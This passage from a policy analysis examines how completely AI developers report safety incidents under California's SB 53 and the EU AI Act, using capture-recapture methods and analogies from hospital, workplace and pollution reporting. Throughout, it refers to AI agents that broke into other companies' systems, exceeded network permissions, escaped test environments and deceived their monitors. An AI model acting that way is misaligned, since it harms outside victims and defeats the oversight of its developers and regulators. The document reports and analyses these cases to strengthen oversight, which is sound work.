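In the known cases from 2026, employees spoke to journalists. Unnamed OpenAI staff told Reuters that they had known about the German wiki for weeks, and another employee spoke to Time. SB 53's own protections do not cover conversations with the press. Any report to the Attorney General is exempt from the public records law, so the public can't look it up. From 1 January 2027 the Attorney General must publish an anonymised yearly summary of the whistleblower reports the office has reviewed. The summary might show that employees reported incidents in a year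 when developers filed no incident reports.

### Summaries of internal risk

Large developers must send Cal OES a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses. Earlier drafts of the bill would have made the assessments public, but late amendments replaced publication with confidential summaries, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025).

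The summaries describe risks, so they need not list events. They are still Cal OES's only regular source of information about unreleased models when no developer has reported an incident. Cal OES knows when to expect a summary, so it can notice when one is missing, whereas a missing incident report looks the same as having no incident to report. SB 53's ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk is not limited to published documents, so a developer that left a serious escape out of its summary might break the law even if the escape itself was not reportable, unless the omission was reasonable and in good faith.

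But the developer writes both the assessment and the summary. Suppose it writes in the summary that its agents sometimes exceeded their network permissions and that engineers have since tightened them. That could accurately describe either a bug or an agent's break-in at another company. Cal OES has no power to demand the logs that would show which it was.

### The Attorney General

Covered employees can sue a developer that retaliates against them, but only the Attorney General can seek SB 53's civil penalties. The Attorney General can sue a large developer for failing to report a critical safety incident or for failing to follow its own published safety framework, which must cover how the company identifies such incidents. If a developer promised in its framework to monitor every evaluation but left some unmonitored, the state could sue even if no event met the reporting threshold. Developers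 can avoid this liability by promising less, however, and they can revise a framework as long as they publish the new version with a justification within 30 days.

The Attorney General's Office can also learn a lot by asking, as OpenAI's figure of more than 80 suggests. But it needs a reason to ask, and in OpenAI's case the Hugging Face attack had been front-page news for months by the time the state sued.

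### What Brussels asked

The AI Office can get information from the provider of a general-purpose model without waiting for a lawsuit. Article 91 of the AI Act lets it require documents and any other information needed to show compliance, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. If the answers are insufficient, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model itself. It can then require corrective measures and, in serious cases, restrict the model's availability in the EU. A provider that gives incomplete or misleading answers risks the same maximum fine as one that fails to report.

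The AI Office sent its first requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq gives 29 August, but the press had reported the requests by the 26th. They were titled "Simple request for information". Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that a company that ignores a request faces a fine only after the Commission has issued a second one.

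The Commission said it had written to more than 30 companies, and its spokesman named safety as one of the main subjects, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026). Euractiv and Mondaq describe two separate sets of requests. One required the 30-odd companies to explain how they comply with copyright rules and to summarise their training data, which would reveal nothing about incidents. The other, on safety, went to some of the developers of the most advanced models, and the Commission has not named them or said how many there were.

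Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told Euractiv that the Commission's safety questions covered how developers stop people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. Mätzler adds that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions on Article 55, which contains the duty to report serious incidents. Judging by Virkkunen's description, a developer could have answered truthfully about its practices without mentioning any event.

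Virkkunen told reporters in Lisbon in November that every company had replied and that the AI Office was still analysing the answers, according to DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques*. On 6 November, the Commission had sent more specific questions to OpenAI and Anthropic. It asked how many incidents had happened, what kinds had occurred in Europe, which models had caused them and how the companies had changed their practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

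Virkkunen said the Commission was asking again because it had received incident reports but lacked a full picture, and had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She added that the companies themselves sometimes do not know what their agents are doing. The Commission appears to have first asked for a total three and a half months after OpenAI admitted its role in the Hugging Face attack.

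Neither round has led to a public outcome yet. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described the EU as "investigating" the two companies in October, but in November Virkkunen described opening investigations as a possible next step. Uuk reported on 24 November that the Commission was still gathering information.

### Why a direct question helps, and where it stops

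A regulator can word a question in terms of facts, so the answer can reveal an event that a reporting duty misses. The developer in the earlier example had revenue of $20 billion, a one-in-ten chance of discovery, and lawyers who saw a one-in-four chance that a court would reject their reading of the law. Its expected fine for not reporting was $15 million, less than the $20 million that a report would cost it. If the AI Office asked the developer to list every occasion on which an agent left its test environment, the company could not rely on the vagueness of "serious incident", because the question does not use the term. If the chance of discovery were still one in ten, a false answer would have an expected fine of $60 million, and the company would do better to tell the truth.

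The November questions, as Virkkunen described them, asked about "incidents". Unless the written version defines the word, each company can apply its own definition, and OpenAI's total could range from a handful to more than 80. The companies could also challenge the questions. A request must state its legal basis and concern the provider's duties under the Act, and it is still disputed whether those duties cover unreleased models. A company can also truthfully omit an escape it never detected.

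The AI Office has stronger powers over finished products than over models. According to Mondaq, it can inspect premises and interview people when it supervises an AI system, such as ChatGPT, built by the same company as the underlying model. Mondaq lists only information requests and evaluations for the models themselves, so an inspector might be able to ask about ChatGPT but not about a research model that never left the company.

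According to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), the Commission is also building secure test environments to examine the most advanced models itself. A test can't show what a model did in June, but it can show that the model tends to break out, which gives officials good reason to ask whether it has already done so.

According to Mätzler, the EU's AI Office can also hear from informants through a whistleblower tool, a complaint tool and a reporting channel for "downstream providers", the businesses that build a general-purpose model into their own products. These businesses have a legal right to complain, and they may hold logs that the developer never sees, so they could expose a failure like the one in the hospital example. Unreleased models have no downstream providers, so these businesses can't report failures in them.

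### Auditors and embedded evaluators

Outside auditors could, in principle, find incidents that a developer has recorded but not reported, though what they can discover depends on what the developer has to show them. California has two new laws on auditors and verifiers, SB 813 and AB 1405. Illinois's law requires annual audits from 2028, so no auditor has done one yet and their depth is uncertain.

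| What the auditor can examine | Event that nobody detected | Event that staff logged as an ordinary bug | Event that lawyers judged not reportable | Event that the company withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written procedures | No | No | No | No |
| File of rejected cases | No | No | Yes, if the developer keeps one | Only if the file is complete |
| Sample of closed engineering tickets | No | Sometimes | Sometimes | Sometimes |
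| Raw logs of what the models did | Sometimes | Sometimes | Often, with the right dates | Sometimes, if the logs survive |

An auditor who reads only the written procedures can confirm that a developer has a sensible process for classifying incidents, yet miss every incident the developer misclassified. Raw logs reveal the most, but no auditor can read millions of sessions, and the developer may not keep the logs long enough. If it deletes them after 90 days, an annual audit has raw evidence for only about a quarter of the year.

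Tickets and rejected cases are easier to review. Suppose a developer closes 2,000 tickets about agent behaviour in a year, and ten of them describe events that should have been reported to the state. An auditor who reads 100 tickets at random has about a 40 percent chance of finding at least one of the ten. If the company's lawyers rejected 40 cases and wrote a page on each, the auditor could read all 40 in a day. Requiring lawyers to write that page would take little work, but it would not help with tickets that never reached them.

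Embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company for a longer period, might learn of such tickets from the engineers. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed his company to admitting such evaluators in his September essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised the same. The closest precedent is the six-day visit to OpenAI by researchers from METR and Redwood Research. They could study what the agents had done, but they focused mostly on 7 to 13 July, and OpenAI's agents had stopped posting on the German wiki by 2 July. Even good access to that week's records would probably not have revealed the posts.

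An evaluator who finds an unreported event must also be free to tell somebody. SB 53 forbids contracts that stop covered employees from going to the Attorney General, but the ban doesn't cover outside evaluators. A developer could therefore ask them to sign a confidentiality agreement that SB 53 would not override, although another law might. The pledges would do more to expose unreported incidents if they let evaluators contact Cal OES or the AI Office without the company's permission.

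### The dispute over verification

Soon after SB 53 passed, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) argued in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* that the law offers "no systematic way to verify compliance". ARI expected enforcement to depend on media reports, whistleblower tips and the Attorney General's suspicions, and so to reach only fairly egregious cases. It wants third-party verification and an agency that can change which incidents developers must report.

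The libertarian think tank Reason Foundation defends the law's light touch in *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*. It argues that disclosure and incident reporting leave room for experimentation and, in a field without agreed standards, give lawmakers the information they need to write better rules later. But it worries that reporting could become a formality, especially the quarterly summaries, which large developers must file even when nothing has changed, and that routine filings could push legislators towards heavier regulation.

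*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), the Carnegie Endowment's report on implementing the law, takes a position between the two. It says that SB 53 trusts companies to design their own safety practices while empowering government bodies to verify their claims. For unreported incidents, this is hard to reconcile with the law's text, which gives Cal OES no means of verification. The report does recognise a gap, saying that California will need to strengthen its evaluation ecosystem and make sure that enough information on serious incidents reaches the government. It also includes how to triage incident information among the early choices that will shape the system for years. Cal OES can make some of those choices without a new law, for example by reviewing every public report. One of the report's writers, Michael Chen, now works at Cal OES.

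Some in Europe make a similar argument, although regulators there have stronger powers. Uuk summarises an open letter to EU leaders from three civil society groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. They object that the most demanding duties depend on providers' self-declarations, and ask the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations.

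The events of 2026 support ARI's prediction about California, where the press and the victims exposed the main cases. But the Commission, which has the powers that ARI says California lacks, also learned of some incidents from the press. It had held those powers for only three months and may use them better with practice. Even then, it couldn't obtain records of events that the developer never noticed, and only a duty to monitor would address that gap. For events that a developer noticed but decided not to report, keeping a file that an auditor could inspect would answer much of ARI's criticism and leave the technical choices to the companies, as Reason Foundation wants.

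SB 53 has no built-in process for considering such a change. Each year, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update three of the law's definitions, and must consider whether outsiders can verify which companies are covered. The three definitions concern who must report and do not include "critical safety incident."

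## Measuring completeness by comparing reports with an outside source

SB 53 gives Cal OES no way to demand a developer's records, but the agency could still estimate how many reports are missing by comparing the reports it receives with a list of incidents compiled by someone other than the developers. This method, called record linkage, matches entries on the two lists that describe the same event. If the outside list contains 15 reportable events and Cal OES has reports for six of them, developers reported 40 percent of the events on that list. Researchers have long used record linkage to check reports of workplace injuries and harm to patients.

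The second list works best when its compilers have their own reason to record an event. A hospital bills for treating a broken hip whether or not the patient's nursing home reports the fall. The list also has to include only events that meet the legal threshold for reporting. If five of the 15 events fell below it and developers rightly didn't report them, the reporting rate rises from 40% (six of 15) to 60% (six of ten). Careful lawyers disagree about which AI incidents the law covers, so the choice of which events to count could alone change the result by 20 percentage points.

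Matching also takes judgement. A victim may have recorded an unknown intruder on 11 July, while the developer's filing describes a loss of network isolation that it discovered on 20 July. Somebody has to decide whether these are the same event. Missing one of the six matches lowers the rate to five in 15, or 33 percent, and a false match raises it.

### From a match rate to a total

A match rate covers only the events that outsiders found. Capture-recapture, a method that began in wildlife biology and population counts, also estimates how many events are on neither the developer's list nor the outsiders'. To estimate the number of fish in a lake, a biologist catches some, marks them, puts them back and later catches a second batch. If 40 percent of the second batch carry a mark, the biologist probably marked about 40 percent of all the fish.

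Filed reports correspond to the marked fish. Let *N* be the unknown number of reportable events, *n*₁ the number that developers filed, *n*₂ the number on the outside list and *m* the number on both. Completeness is *n*₁/*N*. If outsiders are as likely to find a filed event as an unfiled one, the filed share of their list, *m*/*n*₂, should be about the same as the filed share of all events. Setting the two shares equal gives

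*N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*.

Suppose developers file 12 reports in a year, outsiders list 15 events, and six events appear on both lists. The estimated total, *N*, is then 12 × 15 / 6 = 30 events, so completeness is about 12/30, or 40 percent. The two lists together contain 21 different events, so the estimate implies nine more that are on neither list.

The outsiders found six of the 12 filed events, so they probably find about half of all events. Nobody has an equivalent figure for the incidents of 2026.

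### When both lists catch the same events

The formula assumes that the set of events doesn't change between the two lists, so both must cover the same period and the same kind of event. It also assumes that appearing on one list doesn't change an event's chance of appearing on the other, and that every event has the same chance of appearing on a given list. AI incidents would probably violate the last two assumptions, because serious incidents are harder for a developer to leave out and easier for outsiders to notice.

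Suppose 60 reportable events happen, of which ten are serious and 50 are quiet. Developers file 80 percent of the serious events and 20 percent of the quiet ones, for a total of 18. Outsiders find half of the serious events and a tenth of the quiet ones, for a total of ten. Five events appear on both lists, four of them serious. The formula then gives 18 × 10 / 5, or 36 events, and a completeness of 50 percent. The true figures are 60 events and 30 percent. The completeness estimate is too high because serious events, which developers are more likely to file, make up half of the outside list but only a sixth of all events.

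One remedy is to apply the formula to each group separately. The grave events give 8 × 5 / 4 = 10 and the quiet ones give 10 × 5 / 1 = 50, both of which are correct. But the second estimate depends on a single match. If the five quiet events outsiders found had happened to include two filed ones instead of one, the estimate would have been 25.

The formula can also overestimate the number of events. A journalist who knows what a developer has already admitted will look for what it hasn't, so fewer outside events will match a filing. If only two of 15 match, the formula gives 90 events, and much of that total may come from how the journalist chose the cases.

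### Workplace injuries in six states

Boden and Ozonoff (2008), in *Capture–Recapture Estimates of Nonfatal Workplace Injuries and Illnesses*, applied the method to official injury records in Minnesota, New Mexico, Oregon, Washington, West Virginia and Wisconsin. Their first list came from an annual US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) survey of about 165,000 workplaces, in which employers must report injuries. Their second list was the paid claims in each state's workers' compensation system. Whether a claim is filed depends partly on the injured worker, who loses benefits without one.

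The researchers used injuries from 1998 to 2001 that kept people off work long enough to count in both systems. Two records counted as a match if they agreed on eight items, such as the worker's name and sex, the employer and the date of injury. This rule produced 90 to 95 percent of the matches. For the rest, software ranked likely pairs and two people judged them.

In the scaled-up Wisconsin sample, the compensation system recorded 176,799 injuries and the mandatory survey recorded 152,069, with 111,484 appearing in both. The formula gives a total of about 241,000, so the compensation system recorded 73 percent of injuries and the survey 63 percent. Roughly 24,000 appeared in neither.

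Boden and Ozonoff then adjusted the estimates for differences in age, sex, industry, type of injury and size of employer, which changed them little. The share of injuries recorded by the survey ranged from 51 percent in New Mexico to 76 percent in West Virginia, and the share recorded by the compensation systems ranged from 65 percent in Minnesota to 93 percent in Washington. Across the six states, they estimate that the survey missed almost 340,000 injuries, that the compensation systems missed over 180,000, and that about 69,000 appeared in neither.

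Even these figures probably overstate how completely employers report injuries. In some workplaces the same person fills in the survey and files the compensation claims, and an injury that a worker never mentions to a supervisor rarely enters either system. An injury missing from one system is therefore more likely to be missing from the other. Estimating the strength of this link takes a third list or a further assumption, so Boden and Ozonoff recalculated their results for several possible strengths.

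They measured the dependence between the lists with an odds ratio, which divides the odds that an injury in the survey also reached the compensation system by the same odds for an injury not in the survey. A ratio of one means that the lists are independent. The number of events on neither list is the ratio times the number only on the first list times the number only on the second, divided by the number on both. In the AI example, six events were only in the filings, nine were only on the outside list and six were on both, so the number on neither list is nine times the ratio.

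| Odds ratio | Events on neither list | Total events | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 30 | 40% |
| 3 | 27 | 48 | 25% |
| 5 | 45 | 66 | 18% |

With a ratio of five, the estimated number of injuries the survey missed rises from almost 340,000 to more than 610,000, and the share it captured in New Mexico drops from 51 to 37 percent. Boden and Ozonoff therefore treat the estimate that assumes independence as the minimum number of injuries and the maximum completeness. A regulator who estimated that AI filings were 40 percent complete should usually read that as "at most 40 percent", unless the outside list concentrated on incidents developers hid.

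A household survey in Oregon supports a strong link between the lists. It suggested that the compensation system received 54 percent of injuries in 2001 and 61 percent in 2002. Boden and Ozonoff's estimate for the state is 77 percent if the lists are independent and 61 percent if the ratio is five. But the household survey included injuries that caused no lost workdays, which people are less likely to claim for, so the agreement may be a coincidence.

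Boden and Ozonoff's results remain open to dispute, partly because they depend on the matching rules. An earlier capture-recapture study of Michigan estimated that the BLS survey captured only 32 percent of cases. Boden and Ozonoff suspect that the difference arose partly from how each team handled companies with several sites, since the survey covers single workplaces and compensation data usually cover whole firms. They didn't think the available data could reliably distinguish a firm's sites, so they estimated what share of each firm the survey had sampled.

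*Examining evidence on whether BLS undercounts workplace injuries and illnesses* (2008), a BLS review of the wider debate, gives estimates of the undercount that range from 20 to 70 percent. *Comparing Workers' Compensation claims with establishments' responses to the SOII* (Nestoriak and Pierce, 2009), also published by BLS, re-examines Boden and Ozonoff's comparison. Even with hundreds of thousands of records that included names and dates of injury, researchers could not settle how many cases were missing.

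### Harm in hospitals

Reviewers can also read a random sample of medical records to find harm that nobody reported. The Office of Inspector General of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG) did this for 780 patients discharged from hospital in October 2008 who were on Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older people. Screening by coders and nurses and a check for readmissions narrowed the sample to 420 cases. Physicians then read those files and found 302 events in which care had harmed a patient. The hospitals answered questions about 293 of them.

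About half of the states ran systems for reporting such events. HHS OIG's *Few Adverse Events in Hospitals Were Reported* (2012) compared each event with the rules of the state where it happened. Hospitals had reported three of the 35 events that required a report. That is a completeness of 9 percent, but with so few events, a simple 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 2 to 23 percent. Most of the 35 events (22) also came from one state, Pennsylvania, which required reports of harm regardless of severity.

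Hospitals never recorded almost all of these events, so nobody could decide whether to report them. Their internal systems had recorded only four of the 35, and they reported three of those four to the state. For the other 31, the hospital had no record that staff had recognised an event, though staff had often treated the patient for it, sometimes with life-saving measures. They stopped the bleeding but didn't think of it as something to report, much as an engineer might see an AI agent's misuse of a password as a permissions bug and simply fix it.

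*Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (HHS OIG, 2012) examined whether staff had entered 293 events into their hospitals' internal reporting systems. Every hospital had such a system, but staff had entered only 40 of the events, or 14 percent. Administrators thought that staff had not seen most of the unreported events as reportable, often because nobody had made an obvious error or because the harm was a known side effect. A quarter of all the events were of kinds that staff usually reported. None of the 34 hospitals whose administrators HHS OIG interviewed kept a list of events that staff had to report.

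HHS OIG found no significant difference between staff's reporting of serious harm and of temporary harm. Staff reported two of the 18 events that caused death or permanent disability. All three events reported to the states involved temporary harm, while six of the 32 not reported to them had contributed to a death. Familiarity apparently mattered more than severity, because staff reported every patient fall in the sample but only one of 17 events involving catheters. An AI developer may likewise report a break-in, which security teams already know how to recognise, more readily than a model that deceives its monitors.

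HHS OIG repeated the exercise with patients discharged in October 2018. Hospitals had captured 94 of 266 harm events, or 35 percent, according to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*. They had not captured 49 percent, and HHS OIG couldn't tell for the remaining 16 percent. In its 2025 report, *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, HHS OIG attributes the missed events partly to narrow definitions of harm. It considers the 35 percent a likely improvement on 2008, but the newer study counted events captured by any surveillance system, and medical record reviews had flagged over half of those. Hospitals may have become better at searching their files without their staff reporting much more.

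The filing results were worse than before. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* (2025) covers only the 94 events that hospitals knew about, so it measures reporting separately from detection. Federal or state rules required hospitals to report 15 of these events, and they reported five. Some hospitals had misapplied the criteria. Staff at one thought a patient had arrived with an infection, which would have exempted it from reporting, but HHS OIG's physicians found that it had developed more than three days after arrival. Hospitals reported one of the eight events that states required them to report, and two of the unreported events had contributed to deaths.

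Multiplying the rates for the two steps gives a rough figure for the whole chain. If hospitals capture reportable events about as often as other harm (35 percent) and file a third of those, completeness is about 12 percent, only slightly better than the 9 percent of 2008. The two studies suggest different remedies. In the first, most of the loss came from failures to recognize events, which training and clear lists of events might reduce. In the second, the hospital already knew of the harm and either misread the rule or couldn't say whether it had reported it.

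Both studies have limits. HHS OIG asked hospitals about events that were years old, and in the later study it counted a "don't know" as unreported, which may make underreporting look worse than it was. But reviewers can find only harm that shows up in files the hospitals wrote themselves, so the true number of events is probably higher, which would make completeness even lower.

### Serious falls and drug reactions

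Hospital bills partly solve that problem because a different organisation writes them. US nursing homes must record residents' falls in assessments that the government uses for public quality ratings. HHS OIG's *Nursing Homes Failed To Report 43 Percent of Falls With Major Injury* compared these assessments with hospital bills for residents with a major injury. LTCCC's *Senior Care Policy Briefing* (2025), from an advocacy group for people in long-term care, reports that nursing homes left out nearly 18,400 of 42,000 such falls between July 2022 and June 2023. The share they left out ranged from 21 percent in South Dakota to 64 percent in Washington, DC. HHS OIG (2026) notes that in an earlier check on patients receiving care at home, providers had not accurately reported 55 percent of falls with major injury.

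A fall that puts someone in hospital with a broken hip is very easy to recognise as a reportable event, so failure to recognise these falls can't be the main reason they go unreported, as it is for most hospital harm. Nursing homes also have a motive to leave them out, because a high fall rate lowers a public rating, and HHS OIG found that the homes with the lowest published rates were the least likely to report. The comparison doesn't prove intent, since homes that keep poor records would also show low rates. But it does show that reporters can miss two events in five even when a rule is mandatory, clear and easy to apply.

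Voluntary systems do worse. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviews 37 studies from 12 countries. Each study looked intensively for harmful reactions to medicines, for instance in general practices or hospitals, and then checked how many had reached a regional or national reporting system. In the median study, 94 percent had not, and the middle half of the studies ranged from 82 to 98 percent. Doctors mostly report such reactions by choice. *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* (García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues, 2023), which describes the system as voluntary, cites earlier evidence that underreporting depends strongly on what health workers know and think about reporting.

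Serious drug reactions were somewhat more likely to be reported, but not everywhere. In five general practice studies, median underreporting was 95 percent for all reactions and 80 percent for the more serious ones. In five hospital studies, the median for serious reactions was still 95 percent. In the 19 studies that followed one serious reaction to one drug, the median was 85 percent.

The 94 percent median can't be used as a forecast for AI developers. Doctors report on other companies' products, one patient at a time, and often can't tell whether the drug or the illness caused a symptom. A frontier developer has a legal duty to report, and it has lawyers and its own logs. The mandatory systems are a closer comparison, and their rates differ widely.

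| Reports | Duty | Outside source | Share that reached the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workplace injuries, six states (Boden and Ozonoff) | Mandatory for surveyed employers | Compensation claims | At most 51–76%, depending on the state |
| Hospital harm, 2008 (HHS OIG) | Mandatory under state rules | Physicians' review of medical records | 3 of 35 (9%) |
| Hospital harm that the hospital had captured, 2018 (HHS OIG) | Mandatory under federal or state rules | Physicians' review, then a survey of hospitals | 5 of 15 (33%) |
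| Serious nursing home falls, 2022–23 (HHS OIG) | Mandatory | Hospital bills | 57% |
| Adverse drug reactions (Hazell and Shakir) | Mostly voluntary | Intensive searches for cases | 6% in the median study |

Reporting rates are highest for events that someone outside the reporting organisation also records for financial reasons. The lowest rate under mandatory reporting is for events that only hospital staff could have noticed. AI incidents with an outside victim are probably more like the falls and injuries, and deception during internal use is more like the unrecognised hospital harm.

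### Pollution that instruments can measure

Some regulators can compare reports with physical measurements, which don't require anyone to decide what counts as an event. US law requires certain industrial facilities to report each year how much they release of each of 581 toxic chemicals, according to GAO's *EPA Actions Could Reduce Environmental Information Available to Many Communities*. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes the figures in its Toxics Release Inventory and runs monitors that measure some of these chemicals in the air.

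De Marchi and Hamilton (2006), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, compared plants' reported emissions with monitor readings and found that large drops in the reports did not always come with similar drops at the monitors. They also tested the leading digits of the reported numbers. In many natural sets of figures that span several orders of magnitude, about 30 percent of the numbers start with a 1 and fewer than 5 percent with a 9, a pattern called Benford's law. The monitor readings showed this kind of declining pattern, so the reports should have shown it too. The reports for lead and nitric acid, two heavily regulated chemicals, did not, and de Marchi and Hamilton concluded that plants were not reporting those emissions accurately.

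Neither test shows that any particular plant lied. A monitor also picks up pollution from traffic and from plants that don't have to report, so a plant's honest reduction might not show up in the monitor's readings. Odd leading digits can also come from engineers rounding their estimates, and they don't show whether the estimates are too high or too low. The digit test also needs many numbers, so it would be useless for a few dozen AI incident reports, most of which would describe an event rather than an amount.

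A national study in the journal *Science* estimated that the US oil and gas industry emits 13 million metric tons of methane a year, nearly 60 percent more than the EPA's estimate, according to the University of Michigan's *Oil, gas methane emissions 60 percent higher than EPA reports* (2018). That is 2.3 percent of gas production, compared with 1.4 percent in the official inventory. The researchers measured emissions at individual sites and checked the results against readings from aircraft.

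The EPA's inventory is an official estimate, not a simple tally of company reports, so the gap doesn't measure how much companies concealed. The researchers thought the official methods probably missed gas that escapes when equipment malfunctions. A small number of very large leaks, from "super emitters", account for about a third of the industry's methane. An inventory that assumes normal operation can therefore be accurate for most sites and far too low in total. Monitoring an AI model only for the misbehaviour its developer expects has the same weakness, because the developer may not have anticipated the rare failures that cause most of the harm.

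### What could serve as the second list for AI

Notices from victims are the closest equivalent to hospital bills. Hugging Face had its own reasons to investigate the July break-in, whoever was responsible. But a victim often can't tell that the intruder was an AI agent, as the RubyGems case showed. A regulator that knew which network addresses developers use for training and testing could look for them in victims' logs. The AI Office might be able to ask for the addresses, but Cal OES has no power to. This check would still miss agents that operate through stolen accounts or other people's servers.

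The outside researchers who uncovered several of the 2026 cases worked from public traces and did not need a victim to complain. But their findings are hard to use in the formula. They mostly searched for OpenAI's agents after OpenAI had become news, so their list is weak evidence about other developers. Also, if a developer reports an event to the AI Office because researchers have just published it, the event appears on both lists and reporting looks more complete than it was. A fair comparison would count only the filings that developers made before the outside publication.

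Public logs such as wiki edit histories, package registries and the records of web-scanning services offer a more systematic source. Like air monitors, they were running before anyone suspected a problem. Researchers could pick days at random and search each day's records for agent activity, so that their findings would not depend on which company was in the news. However, the logs cover only the open web, and most of what they contain would fall below either law's reporting threshold. For example, an agent's failed probe of a statistics site is probably not reportable.

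Public archives such as the AI Incident Database often get their cases from the press, which often gets them from the developer, so they can't reveal incidents that developers keep to themselves. They can still help check whether a developer files state reports for the reportable incidents it announces publicly, but only the agency that holds the confidential filings can do that check.

Capture-recapture also leaves out events that no outsider could find, such as a model deceiving its developer during internal use, and adding more outside lists doesn't help. If the formula gives an estimate of 30 events, the estimate would still be 30 even if developers had another 50 internal events that they never reported. The hospital studies suggest that the only real alternative is to have independent reviewers read a random sample of the developer's own records.

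### What a handful of events can support

The 40 percent estimate in the worked example is based on only 15 events, six of which matched a filing. If each event on the outside list had the same independent chance of being filed, the 95 percent confidence interval for that chance would run from about 16 to 68 percent. With 12 filings, the total number of reportable events could be anywhere from the 21 already known to about 73. Narrowing the interval to ten points either side of 40 percent would require an outside list of roughly 90 reportable events, far more than anyone has found.

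The real figures give an even less precise estimate. The AI Office received reports on one or two of the three incidents (Hugging Face, wiki and RubyGems). Even if all three were reportable and a fair sample, one report would be compatible with completeness anywhere from 1 to 91 percent, and two reports with anywhere from 9 to 99 percent.

A small sample can refute a claim of near-perfect reporting. Suppose outsiders document five clearly reportable events and the regulator has no filing for any of them. If developers filed 80 percent of such events, the chance of all five being missing would be about one in 3,000. With 95 percent confidence, completeness would be below 45 percent, and with ten misses out of ten it would be below 26 percent. This works only if the outsiders chose the events without knowing whether developers had filed them. If they publish an event because the developer hid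 it, the five misses are not evidence of how many other events the developer reported.

A regulator could build a larger sample by counting a broader class of event, such as every case in which an agent entered a system without permission. It would first have to require reports on that whole class, so that there were reports to match with the outside source. It could also pool several years, although developers' reporting habits may change in between. Combining developers is riskier, because a company that publishes its failures could differ from one that publishes none as much as South Dakota's nursing homes differ from Washington's. The pooled figure would then describe neither company.

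Three lists would be better than two. With filings, victims' notices and events found in public logs, a statistician could estimate how strongly two of the lists tend to include the same events, which Boden and Ozonoff could only assume. But three lists would split the 21 known events into seven groups, one for each combination of lists an event could appear on. That is an average of three events per group, so one or two mistaken matches could change the result.

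Cal OES would have to do the matching itself because California's filings are confidential. It could publish in its yearly summary how many events on a named public list it judged reportable and how many of those it had received a filing for. These totals need not identify the companies that failed to file, provided the list is long enough and includes events from several developers. If the list had only three incidents, all from one company, any missing filing would be that company's.

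## What audits and investigations found in the reporters' own files

Events that no outsider noticed can be found only in the reporter's own files. No regulator is known to have searched an AI developer's files for such events, but auditors and investigators have done so at universities and manufacturers that also decided for themselves which events to report.

### Universities under audit

The Clery Act requires US colleges to publish how many crimes of certain types people reported on their campuses. The count excludes crimes that nobody reported, so a gap between the number of reports a university received and the number it published comes mainly from how its staff handled and classified those reports.

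Corey Rayburn Yung, a law professor at the University of Kansas, studied how universities' reported sexual assault counts changed when the US Department of Education audited them. The university's press release, *Professor* (2015), says he looked only at the 269 universities with at least 10,000 students. The department had audited 31 of them since 2001, and Yung compared each one's figures before, during and after the audit. Reported sexual assaults rose by about 44 percent during audits, then fell to a level statistically indistinguishable from the starting point, according to the study's abstract, reproduced in PreventConnect's *Clery reporting and prevention* (2015). This happened even at universities that the department had fined.

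If the audited figures were complete, the universities normally published about 100 of every 144 reported assaults. They therefore left out about 31 percent, while the press release's headline put underreporting at as much as 44 percent. The missing share would be larger if universities still omitted some cases during the audits.

Yung ran the same comparison for burglary, robbery and aggravated assault, and found no statistically significant change. (PreventConnect puts the average rise for these crimes at closer to 10 percent.) Staff need little judgement to classify a burglary, but a campus sexual assault often involves two people who know each other, a dispute about consent and competing accounts. Staff can therefore more easily dismiss it for lack of evidence, as Yung told his university. Universities also had more to lose from these cases. PreventConnect lists damage to staff careers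 and the university's reputation, and complaints under Title IX, the federal law against sex discrimination in education, which carried much larger fines than the Clery Act.

An organisation can therefore report one class of event well and another badly in the same year, under the same law. Even if an AI developer promptly reported every injury its models caused, that would be weak evidence of how well it reports cases of a model deceiving its monitors, where the test for what must be reported is vaguer and the facts are more embarrassing.

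The rise during audits has at least three other possible explanations. One is that students come forward more often when they know the government is investigating. Yung thinks this unlikely because few people hear about the audits. According to Pacific Standard's *University Assault Audits Don't Tell the Full Story*, he found only 17 media reports of the audits before 2009. Police forces around the universities also recorded no similar increase.

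Recorded assaults might also have risen because nervous staff recorded doubtful cases as assaults while auditors were watching. In that case, the audited figures would be the wrong ones. The steady burglary counts don't rule this out, because burglaries are as hard to overcount as to undercount. Someone would have to reread the case files to find out which figures are right.

The timing of the audits is a further problem. The department can audit a university at random or in response to a particular event. If an unusually bad year prompts an audit, the count will be high during the audit and lower afterwards even if the university keeps perfect records. At Pennsylvania State University, the reported rate rose 14-fold during the investigation that followed revelations about Jerry Sandusky, a former assistant football coach. Some victims probably came forward because the case was national news.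 If all 31 universities in the group had started at the same rate and 30 had not changed, a 14-fold rise at one would have raised the average by 42 percent. Penn State's low starting rate would have reduced its effect on the average, though, and a rise at only one university would normally fail a significance test. Undercounting is still the most likely explanation, but 44 percent is a rough figure.

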